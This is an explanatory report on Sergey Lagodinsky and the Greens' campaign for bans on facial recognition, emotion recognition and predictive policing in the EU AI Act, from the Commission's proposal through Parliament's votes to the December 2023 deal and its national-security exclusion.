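# Sergey Lagodinsky and the Greens' fundamental-rights stance in the EU AI Act negotiations

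## Lagodinsky's role and the law he was negotiating

The AI Act is a European Union law that sets common rules for selling and using artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In between, the European Parliament and the national governments reworked the text. Among other things, they disagreed about how far police may use AI to recognise people in public places.

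Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawyer and Member of the European Parliament (MEP), negotiated the AI Act with his Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak. They represented Greens/EFA, the parliamentary group of Green and regionalist parties, which then also included the Pirate MEPs. Lagodinsky had practised at the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe, according to the Wilson Center's *Sergey Lagodinsky*, and he entered Parliament in July 2019. He was already working on AI before the Commission drafted the Act. Parltrack's *Sergey LAGODINSKY*, a log of his parliamentary activity, lists him as a negotiator on Parliament's 2020 resolutions on AI ethics and on civil liability for AI, both of which asked the Commission to legislate. He later signed 601 amendments to the AI Act, alone or with colleagues, more than a fifth of all the amendments in that log.

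Van Sparrentak negotiated for the Greens in the internal market committee (IMCO), and Lagodinsky negotiated for them in the civil liberties committee (LIBE), where he was only a substitute member. His senior post was vice-chair of the legal affairs committee.

The Greens started with one negotiator. An early edition of the Parliament research service's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* listed van Sparrentak as the only Green on the file and IMCO, provisionally, as the only responsible committee. The committees argued for seven months over who should lead. On 1 December 2021, the chairs of the political groups split the lead between IMCO and LIBE, as Table.Media reported in *AI regulation* (2021). That decision opened the LIBE seat that Lagodinsky filled. Because LIBE's field includes policing, it also put facial recognition close to the centre of his work.

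Lagodinsky no longer holds the post and in the current term is a vice-president of the group, responsible for foreign affairs and digital policy. The Greens' negotiators for the 2026 revision of the Act are van Sparrentak, again in IMCO, and the Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová in LIBE, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

### What a shadow rapporteur can do

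When a bill reaches Parliament, the responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's amendments, speaks for Parliament on the bill and leads its negotiations. Each of the other political groups may appoint a shadow rapporteur. *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, from the European Parliament, describes the shadow's tasks as coordinating the group's amendments and representing the group in the talks with the governments.

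Because two committees led on the AI Act, it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew, for LIBE. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024) lists twelve shadow rapporteurs, including Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak, with every political group represented.

Parliament's negotiating teams originally consisted of the committee chair and the rapporteur, and Parliament later added shadow rapporteurs to make the teams more representative (Del Monte, 2025, *Understanding trilogue*). A shadow takes part in the negotiations and can propose wording, object to a concession and warn that the group may vote against the result. But the rapporteurs run the negotiation, and a shadow has no veto. Committees and the full Parliament approve a deal by a majority of the votes cast, and the Greens held only about a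 tenth of the seats.

The rules give a minority of that size one formal but weak way to oppose negotiations. MEPs or groups that together make up a tenth of Parliament can force a plenary vote on a committee's decision to open them. Del Monte counts 187 such decisions in the 2019–2024 term, of which opponents challenged 20 and defeated none.

Amending a finished deal is hardly easier. MEPs may table amendments in plenary, but any amendment that passes sends the text back to the governments, so a majority that wants the law has a strong reason to reject them all. A small group therefore has its best chance of shaping a law early on, while the rapporteurs are assembling a majority for Parliament's opening position. To get what they wanted in the AI Act, the Greens had to persuade Benifei and Tudorache, and enough Social Democrats and liberals to outvote the right.

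### From proposal to final vote

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Parliament's substantive work began only on 25 January 2022, when IMCO and LIBE held their first joint discussion. Seven committees were involved in the file, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022). One of them, Lagodinsky's other committee, legal affairs, had exclusive say over some parts of the text, such as the rules on human supervision of AI.

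Benifei and Tudorache (2022) set out their first amendments on 20 April 2022 in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*. By the start of July, other MEPs had proposed more than 3,000 others. The groups did not agree on a common position until 27 April 2023. The two committees adopted it in May by 84 votes to 7, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June with 499 votes in favour. The adopted text was the mandate that Parliament's team had to defend in negotiations with the member states.

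The governments had settled their position in December 2022 in the Council, the institution in which they negotiate and vote on EU laws. Parliament and the Council must pass an identical text, which they usually agree on in trilogues, closed meetings of negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The negotiators work from a table with one column for each institution's version and a fourth for the compromise, which they fill in as they go. Staff deal with the technical points, and the politicians meet to settle the rest. Parliament's team has to report back to its committee after each round, but the EU's courts have criticised the lack of detailed, uniform minutes. A shadow rapporteur's arguments in these meetings are mostly known only from what participants chose to say afterwards.

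The AI Act's first trilogue took place on the evening of the June vote. More followed in July, September, October and December, and the negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

### Four tiers of risk

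The Commission's draft proposed four tiers of AI systems, with stricter rules for those that could do more harm.

The Commission wanted to prohibit four practices it considered unacceptable: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques. High-risk systems, the next tier down, would be legal but subject to duties such as risk management, testing, data quality and human oversight. This tier covered safety components of products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, as well as systems used in eight listed areas, including law enforcement. Providers and users of chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition would have to do little more than tell people what they were dealing with, and the Commission proposed no obligations for other systems.

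Kilian Gross, a Commission official, showed in *AI Act proposal* (2021), a presentation to national officials in the Council, that biometric systems, which work with bodily features such as the face, appeared on every tier. The proposal did not restrict systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Systems that sort people into categories or infer their emotions had to be disclosed to those exposed to them. Remote biometric identification was always high-risk, and police were prohibited from using it live in public.

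Much of the later argument concerned the distinction between "real-time" and "post" remote biometric identification. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a compilation for a workshop organised by the law professor Theodore Christakis, reproduces the draft's definitions along with its other biometric provisions. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, when the user does not know beforehand whether the person sought will be there. It is "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. The Commission included short delays in this definition so that police could not avoid the rule by briefly holding back footage. All other remote identification is "post", which typically means comparing recorded footage from a security camera or a private phone with the database afterwards.

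The definition does not specify how long a delay must be to count as significant, so the same camera, software and database could fall under a ban or outside it depending on how long the police waited.

### The Commission's draft ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the draft banned the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Publicly accessible spaces meant physical places open to the public, whoever owned them, including shops and cinemas as well as streets and stations. Gross told the national officials that the ban applied only if every element of this description was present. He also pointed out that the draft's other prohibitions covered the sale of a system as well as its use, while this one covered only use, so companies could still build real-time identification systems and put them on the market.

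Police could still use such a system where it was strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- looking for particular people who might be victims of a crime, such as missing children;
- averting a terrorist attack, or some other concrete, serious and immediate danger to people's lives or safety;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting a suspect or perpetrator of an offence on the list for the European Arrest Warrant, if the maximum sentence in that country was at least three years.

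Gross gave an example of each: a kidnapped child, a credible warning of an attack at a football match, and a wanted murderer believed to be on the train from Madrid to Barcelona.

Even under an exception, police had to limit each use in time, place and the persons sought. They needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, though in urgent cases they could request it during or after the use. The exceptions applied only if a member state passed a national law setting out the purposes and offences for which it would allow such use, so the ban would have been complete in a country without one.

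The Commission gave its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. It wrote that live identification could affect the private life of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from demonstrating. Officers would also have little opportunity to check a match before acting on it. The Commission nevertheless argued that a substantial public interest outweighed these risks in a few narrowly defined situations. This proportionality argument depended on the conditions being strict enough to keep those situations rare.

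### What the critics found missing

Reclaim Your Face, a campaign of more than 70 civil society organisations whose supporters included two of the Greens/EFA group's Pirate MEPs, welcomed the inclusion of a ban in the draft but called the ban weak. The campaign's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* says the ban left out retrospective ("post") identification, applied only to the police and had wide exceptions. "Biometric mass surveillance" is the campaign's term for untargeted biometric monitoring of public spaces.

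The Commission did not dispute that post identification fell outside the ban. Gross gave the example of police analysing video from the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg to find offenders. As a high-risk system, the software would have needed an outside conformity assessment, and two people would have had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The campaigners replied that post identification is far more common than live identification, and that it allows the authorities to search old footage to identify, for example, a journalist or someone who visited a clinic.

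The critics had the stronger argument here, because the Commission's reasons for the ban only partly support its distinction between live and later use. The lack of time to check a match is a problem only in live use, but people can feel watched in either case. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration has little reason to care whether the police will analyse the footage that afternoon or the following week.

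The ban bound only the police, and campaigners warned that councils, supermarkets and universities could all go on scanning people. Nothing in Article 5 would have stopped them, but the EU's general data protection law already prohibits most biometric identification by private parties, with limited exceptions, and the Commission was relying on it. It is less clear how much that law prevents in practice. Gross mentioned the Danish football club Brøndby IF, which had used live facial recognition outside its stadium since 2019 to identify people barred from matches, under safeguards meant to satisfy the Danish data protection authority. He also noted that "law enforcement" in the draft did not include national security, a limit that became important in the final negotiations.

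The campaigners feared the exceptions would become a "blueprint" for the very surveillance the article was meant to prevent. The list of 32 offences lends this some weight, since it includes fraud, corruption, product piracy and helping people to enter a country illegally alongside murder and terrorism. The three-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence the law allows, so it would not have confined the exception to the gravest cases. The Commission conceded that live identification would be necessary to "highly varying degrees" for the different offences, and left those distinctions to national laws and the authorising bodies.

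Even with a shorter list of exceptions, the system would have scanned bystanders, because finding one suspect in a square requires comparing the face of everyone who crosses it with the database. The conditions in the draft could reduce how often this happened and for how long, but each scan would still include everyone present. A country that wanted the option would also need suitable cameras and software in place beforehand. Someone who objects only to routine scanning might accept a short list of exceptions with a judge in control, but no list would satisfy someone who objects to any scanning of bystanders.

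By June 2022 Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, backed the most comprehensive version of the ban. Tudorache, the other rapporteur, had thought a year earlier that prohibition was the wrong approach, but he now supported all the campaign's demands except extending the ban to post identification. Both shadow rapporteurs of the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, wanted a ban less restrictive than the Commission's.

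## The bans the Greens demanded and what Parliament adopted in June 2023

Lagodinsky proposed his first bans in the legal affairs committee on 24 March 2022, almost four weeks before Benifei and Tudorache published their draft. On 13 June 2022 he signed a second, tougher set in the internal market and civil liberties committees.

### Lagodinsky's amendments

Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces both sets of amendments. In March, Lagodinsky proposed deleting all three exceptions to the Commission's ban on live police identification, along with the authorisation procedure and the clause allowing countries to opt in. He also proposed replacing the Commission's definition of "real-time", which depended on how long identification was delayed, with one covering identification "on a continuous or large-scale basis" that was not limited to "a particular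 past incident". Police could not have avoided the ban by holding footage for a few hours, but they could still have searched recordings of a single robbery or riot.

The March set also included a ban on selling or using "emotion recognition systems other than for the personal use of natural persons". A week later, in the culture and education committee, he proposed outlawing systems for "intrusive monitoring and flagging to identify or deter rule-breaking or fraud". His example was software that watches students during exams.

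By June, Lagodinsky and his co-signatories had dropped the distinction between live and later identification. They wrote in their version of the recitals that later identification carried "different but equally problematic risks", and that cameras with enough memory would amount to a "surveillance time machine", able to trace people's movements and contacts back over an indefinite period. They wanted to prohibit both kinds, for others as well as the police. They also widened "publicly accessible" to include schools, offices, factories and virtual gaming environments.

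The list now also included predictive policing, which Lagodinsky had not added to Article 5 in March. The signatories wrote that systems that profile people or groups to predict offences "undermine the essence of fundamental rights" and that the law should prohibit them. They took the same view of lie detectors, credit scoring and software that decides on welfare benefits. They would have accepted therapeutic and assistive emotion recognition tools for personal use, but only if the tools had been clinically validated and the people affected had helped develop them.

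The Greens also wanted to ban biometric categorisation, the use of data about people's bodies to sort them by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. In March Lagodinsky had only widened the definition to include health, mental ability and personality traits. A ban on discriminatory categorisation was one of five demands that Reclaim Your Face put to MEPs that spring, and several MEPs tabled such a ban.

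### Surveillance and civil society

Lagodinsky gave his reasons at an event in Parliament moderated by Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate MEP in the Greens/EFA group. The speakers described Parliament's position as unfinished, so the event took place before the groups' agreement of April 2023. It was probably held in the second half of 2022 or later, because Lagodinsky already counted the liberals as supporters of a ban.

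Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* quotes him as saying that "there is no civil society which is 'free' if it is under surveillance". He concluded that biometric mass surveillance was a problem for both individual civil rights and society, because democracy depends on non-governmental organisations. The argument about society is more distinctive, because associations and protest movements need people to turn up, including those who mind being scanned, even if others accept the loss of privacy.

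He had tried to write the same idea into the law in March. His definition of harm, printed in the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), added "collective harms such as harm to society, the democratic process and the environment" to injuries suffered by individuals. Under that definition, a system could be harmful even if nobody could show a personal loss.

The civil society argument also does not depend on the technology making mistakes. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, told the same audience that MEPs could not accept these systems even if they made no errors. The Greens often argued from errors as well, but that case gets weaker as the software improves. The civil society argument relies instead on a claim about how people behave when they feel watched, though none of the quoted speakers quantified the effect.

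Lagodinsky then described a disagreement within the emerging majority. He said that "even our conservative friends" accepted a ban on mass surveillance but had not yet agreed "that we need a catalogue". According to Breyer, he meant the MEPs of Renew, the liberal group. Lagodinsky did not say what the catalogue would contain, but speakers at the event named remote identification by police and border guards, emotion and gender recognition, lie detectors, behavioural analysis and crowd control. The choice was apparently between one ban on identifying people in public and a list of separately prohibited practices. In the Greens' view, a single ban would have left the police free to switch from identifying faces to guessing people's ethnicity or mood.

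### The campaign outside Parliament

The group had been campaigning since before the Commission's proposal. Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy* lists hearings, workshops, a video game, a film shown in Belgian cinemas, and visits to Italy and Greece to see surveillance systems in use. The group also invited negotiators from other parties to its public events. These invitations probably mattered more, because the group needed the other parties' votes.

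To support their call for a ban, the Greens commissioned *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU Member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed where European authorities and companies were using remote biometric identification and where this could turn into mass surveillance. An interactive map accompanied the study. In the press release, republished by Statewatch (2021), the Greens said that data protection authorities across the EU had issued warnings, which government agencies had ignored or fought.

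The opinion survey, which YouGov carried out in ten EU countries in March 2021, is weaker evidence. The Greens published the result on the eve of the Commission's proposal. According to Patrick Breyer's *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*, 55% of respondents who took a position opposed facial recognition in public spaces, rising to 61% among those aged 18 to 34. Because these percentages exclude the undecided, opponents were less than half of the whole sample if more than one respondent in eleven took no position. The announcement called the survey representative but gave no sample size, list of countries or wording of the question. Answers could have differed a good deal depending on whether the question was about facial recognition in general or about using it to find a missing child.

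### How a majority formed

After the June 2022 amendments, Reclaim Your Face announced that 177 MEPs from six of the seven political groups, a quarter of Parliament, supported a stronger ban. Only 43 MEPs had tabled such amendments. Of these, 24 proposed a full ban on live and post identification, 18 proposed a full ban on live identification only, and one proposed deleting the exceptions. The campaign reached 177 by counting the 24 as 158, on the grounds that some of them negotiated for their groups or had signed on a whole group's behalf.

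This was an optimistic forecast of the votes, since MEPs do not always follow their negotiators. It was a better guide to the bargaining, because several signatories would help write the compromise. Few MEPs opposed a ban outright. Three EPP members wanted to classify the technology as high-risk instead of prohibiting it, and 14 MEPs on the right wanted a looser ban.

The Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left still needed the liberals. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, which follows a Politico report of September 2022, quotes Tudorache as saying that "the mood has changed" and that most of Renew now backed a ban. Renew had looked at exemptions for the police and concluded that it would be very hard to control them or hold anyone accountable. Liberals could accept this practical objection without sharing Lagodinsky's view of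 civil society, which probably made the ban easier for them to support. Meanwhile, some governments wanted a further exception for threats to critical infrastructure.

On 11 May 2023 the EPP lost a separate committee vote on live identification, but it won a concession on recorded footage, which police could search with court authorisation. Most members could then vote for the text as a whole. The European Parliament's *Roll call vote results IMCO-LIBE voting session 11 May 2023* (2023) lists members of the EPP and of both groups to its right among those in favour. Parliament's version of the law therefore had much wider support than its strictest ban.

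### The EPP reopens the question

In the week before the plenary vote, the EPP tabled amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks, and pursuing suspects in serious crimes. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that this surprised other MEPs, who thought the concession on recorded footage had settled the matter.

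In the debate on 13 June, Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the left and the centre of putting ideology before safety and said they would have to explain themselves to the public. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers argued that the Commission's draft was balanced and that police would use the exceptions only in very targeted situations. The EPP also proposed a recital stating that the benefits, "particularly children's safety and life", could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances.

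The missing child was the strongest of these cases, because hours matter, police have no interest in the child's political activity, and a judge could limit the search to one face and one district. Tudorache replied that Parliament's text still let police use biometrics after a serious crime, with judicial authorisation. That only partly answered the argument, since a child who has wandered off is not the victim of a crime. Even after an abduction, police might have been unable to use them, because the wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers only serious offences under Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. That list includes terrorism, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children, but not kidnapping as such.

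Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, argued that criminals who wanted to hide would succeed and innocent people would suffer. In *Historic vote* (2023), Patrick Breyer argued that the exceptions would always give police a reason to scan everyone, since courts always have many people on their wanted lists. The Greens later added that in 2021 more than 6,000 people suspected of the offences covered were wanted under European Arrest Warrants. This argument is convincing against the exception for suspects, but much weaker against a search for one named child, which ends when someone finds the child.

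Breyer also cited false alarm rates of up to 99%. Even accurate software can produce such a rate when very few of the people scanned are wanted. If 100,000 people pass a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches 1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so 99% of the alarms will be wrong. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, about half the alarms would be wrong. Better software can therefore address much of this objection, though it would still scan all 100,000 people.

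MEPs rejected the exception for missing people by 300 votes to 268, according to The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023). Seventeen MEPs changing sides would have reversed the result. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reports wider margins on the other votes, with 335 to 235 for the ban without exceptions and 327 to 233 against the EPP's recital. Benifei told the EPP afterwards that it was better to respect pacts because "otherwise, you lose face."

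### The bans in the mandate

Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its version of Article 5 extended the Commission's ban on social scoring from public authorities to everyone, and prohibited:

- real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose;
- post identification in recorded footage of those spaces, unless the police have prior judicial authorisation and strictly need it for a targeted search connected to a specific serious crime that has already happened;
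- biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics, except in approved therapy with the person's consent;
- predicting offences from profiling, or from people's personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour;
- inferring emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education;
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras.

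Parliament adopted a shorter and narrower list of bans than Lagodinsky had asked for. He had wanted to ban emotion recognition except for personal use, but Parliament's mandate would still have let shops and advertisers infer customers' emotions from their faces, subject to the rules for high-risk systems summarised in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023). Lie detectors remained in the high-risk tier wherever other laws allowed them. Parliament did not ban credit scoring or automated welfare decisions, and its definition of public space still covered only physical places. The ban on live identification still covered its use but not its sale. In *Big win for fundamental rights*, ECNL welcomed most of the text but regretted that MEPs had not banned harmful AI systems used in migration.

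The same day, Parliament rejected one further ban by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions. *Amendment 1* (Breyer, Daly and colleagues, 2023) would have prohibited AI for "detecting, monitoring or analysing the behaviour" of people in public spaces at a distance. It was aimed at software that alerts the authorities to "abnormal" conduct without identifying anyone. France had just passed a law allowing broadly similar systems for the 2024 Paris Olympics, to spot abandoned packages and dangerous crowding. Many of the amendment's 62 signatories were Greens, but neither Lagodinsky nor van Sparrentak signed it. The two may have felt bound by the compromise they had negotiated, particularly while their allies were accusing the EPP of breaking it.

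### What the Greens said about the vote

Greens/EFA wrote in its press release that day, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), that MEPs had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance in Europe's public spaces". That was accurate for live identification, but not for identification from recorded footage, which the text still allowed police to use with court approval.

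Breyer had argued the same week that looking for one person means scanning everyone, which is as true of a recording as of a live camera. His argument weakens a defence the Greens could have made of the phrase, that the exception allowed only targeted searches and not "mass" surveillance. The failed amendment is a bigger problem for the claim. The study the group had commissioned covered "biometric and behavioural" mass surveillance together, and the group's own campaign objected to technology that judges people abnormal by how they look or act. By that standard, Parliament had just declined to ban a major part of what the Greens were campaigning against. BIA's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, apparently a repost of Parliament's own press release, also overstates the result by announcing a "full ban" on AI for biometric surveillance.

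Lagodinsky also listed in the release the bans on biometric mass surveillance, on recognising emotions, gender or sexual orientation, and on predictive policing, and said, "All of these bans were not part of the Commission proposal". He was right about emotion recognition, categorisation and predictive policing, which the Commission had left legal, but wrong about biometric surveillance. The Commission had already proposed to prohibit live identification by the police, with exceptions, and by 2023 Lagodinsky had spent more than a year amending that ban. Parliament removed the exceptions and extended the ban to everyone else and to recorded footage. The day before the Commission published its proposal, Breyer had complained that a leaked draft contained no such ban, which was a fair complaint at that point.

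He also called the bans "a big win for our group". The Greens had asked for them early and in more detail than Parliament accepted, so they could fairly claim some of the credit. But Benifei had also backed the full ban, and it would not have had a majority if Renew had not changed its mind in 2022.

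## The December 2023 deal: police exceptions and the national-security exclusion

Parliament negotiated its bans with governments that wanted few of them. In early 2025, Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, published an account of the governments' internal discussions, based on more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". Eight countries, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later expressed support.

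A year later, the ambassadors were discussing Parliament's bans. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". France, Italy and five other countries wanted to let police use live identification for more offences, and Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. In a paper of 24 November 2023, France defended searching for people by visible signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge, if those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

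Police forces lobbied too. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes an internal document crediting an informal group of senior officers with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics.

### The Greens in the German government

The Greens' role in Germany's governing coalition with the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP complicated matters for the Green MEPs. The German government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it had voted for the Council's position in December 2022 and added a statement that it still saw room for improvement.

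Five days after the deal, Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a justice ministry official, told the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany had always sought a ban on live identification but wanted to allow the use of recorded footage, according to an extract from the committee's minutes, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). The Council had no majority for a strict ban on live use. The German Greens were therefore part of a government that wanted to allow identification from recorded footage, which Green MEPs had tried to ban.

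### The negotiations of 6 to 8 December

The last trilogue took more than 36 hours, and its first session ran for 22 hours without a break, according to ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The negotiators began with the rules for large general-purpose AI models. An official who was present told Investigate Europe that they reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning. ECNL, which campaigned for stricter rules, complained that Spain, then chairing the Council, pressed sleepless MEPs to accept concessions on policing and national security that had never come up in the preparatory meetings.

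Maximilian Henning published the Council's proposed text, headed "Prohibitions – final deal", in *The Member States' Wish List*. The proposal would have let police use biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinion if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime. The ban on emotion recognition would have covered only workplaces and education. Police could have searched recorded footage without a judge's approval and used live identification for three purposes, including to pursue people suspected of any of 19 kinds of offence.

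Parliament's side split over these demands. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes that Tudorache supported them at least for a time. Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, also supported them; her party governed Spain and wanted the country's presidency to end successfully. Benifei, from the same group, opposed them. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions. The Greens depended on both rapporteurs, so Tudorache's hesitation left them with little leverage.

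Officials then turned the agreement into legal text. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and shadow rapporteur, accused the Spanish presidency in January of departing from the agreement on crucial points, and objected above all to the wording on biometric recognition. Comparing the adopted law with the earlier summaries of the deal gives her some support. Parliament's announcement said police could search recorded footage only for people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", but the adopted law has no such limit. The law also allows live searches for missing people, which appeared neither in the announcement nor in the Council's list.

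### Live identification

Article 5(1)(h) of the adopted Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly need it for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
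- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

These are the Commission's three exceptions, somewhat tightened. The list of offences fell from 32 to 16, and an offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. During the trilogue, negotiators removed computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the Council's list of 19 offences but kept armed robbery, sabotage and environmental crime. They also restored the exception for missing people, which MEPs had rejected by 32 votes in June, and limited the ban to law enforcement again, whereas Parliament had wanted it to apply to everyone.

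As in the Commission's draft, the exceptions apply only in countries that pass their own law, and a court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

The European Commission's *Recital 35* explains that in an emergency, police can start using the system without approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. The Council had asked for a 48-hour deadline. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, they can postpone the registration but not the assessment, although the Council had wanted to let them postpone both.

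The public learns less from registration than the Greens suggested. In its early 2024 account of the deal, Greens/EFA listed "registration of each use in a public database" among the conditions. Under Article 49(4), police register the system rather than each use, in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

Police must separately notify two national authorities of each use. The law professor Douwe Korff, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, objected that police could do this afterwards and might not have to hand over sensitive operational details. He doubted that this was effective oversight.

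### Recorded footage

The Greens lost more on post identification. Parliament wanted to ban it with a narrow exception, but the Act classifies it as high-risk and sets special rules for police in Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Those rules apply when investigators search for a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence", however minor. Investigators must obtain approval beforehand or request it within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it, provided that a court can review the decision. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time, as long as they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

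This last exemption covers a very common use of the technology. If a shop camera records an unknown thief, police can run the face through their database without approval. They need approval once they have a suspect and want to search other footage for that person. Before he had seen the full text, Meyer-Cabri told the Bundestag committee that requiring a judge's approval would be an important barrier against loopholes. The requirement turned out to be weaker than he had described.

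The article prohibits police from using the software "in an untargeted way", without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person. Police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone on the basis of a match alone. They must record each use in the case file and report annually to the supervisory authorities. But the Commission's original rule that two people must confirm a match no longer applies to police if it is disproportionate under national or EU law.

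Article 26(10) was due to apply from August 2026. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), the German industry association Bitkom welcomed an agreement to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems. The postponement probably delays these police rules too, because they belong to that part of the law. The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025.

### Emotions, categories and predictions

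Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition in four areas. The final ban covers only two of them, workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. Police and border guards can therefore still use lie detectors and similar tools under the high-risk rules. Investigate Europe writes that the ban also stops companies from analysing customers' intentions in shops, but the legal text does not cover customers.

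On biometric categorisation, MEPs defeated the Council's exception for traits linked to a crime. The Act prohibits using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. *Article 5* (2024), a copy of the official wording, exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

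Investigate Europe concluded that police would be free to use systems that determine people's religion or politics. The clause is badly drafted and can be read that way, but Recital 30 suggests a much narrower meaning, since its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour. The broad reading would also exempt police from most of the ban.

Police may not predict that someone will commit an offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. This goes further than the Council's proposal, which would have stopped police from opening an investigation solely because of a prediction. Police can still combine a profile with other information, use software to support an assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime, or predict where crime will happen without naming anyone.

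### The national-security exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including a private company working for an intelligence service. The Act's prohibitions and its rules on approval and registration do not apply to these systems.

The clause in the Council's trilogue list appeared milder than the adopted article. It excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes and stated that the law would not affect national governments' powers over national security. The adopted article adds national security to the excluded purposes. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," an unnamed source on Parliament's side told Investigate Europe.

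In the recitals, the governments justify the national-security exclusion by arguing that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone and that security agencies have particular operational needs and their own national rules. This is a reasonable argument for leaving an agency's own conduct to national law. It is less persuasive as a reason to exempt the companies that sell to these agencies, since the Act mainly regulates what companies put on the European market.

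The legal dispute also concerns private companies. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) cites *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity. If a government makes private firms take part in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, so it arguably conflicts with the treaties as the Court interprets them, and the treaties override the Act.

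A government could answer that the Court was interpreting the scope of existing privacy law, and that legislators may decide what a new regulation covers. The EU has no obvious obligation to regulate every AI system it could. The judges would have to decide whether the treaties only permit the EU to cover private contractors or also prevent it from exempting them.

Even if the exclusion stands, other laws apply. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU data protection law, and with it the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, covers personal data that private firms or police originally collected. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches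 the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replied in effect that such protection usually comes after the violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain or do not expect anyone to listen.

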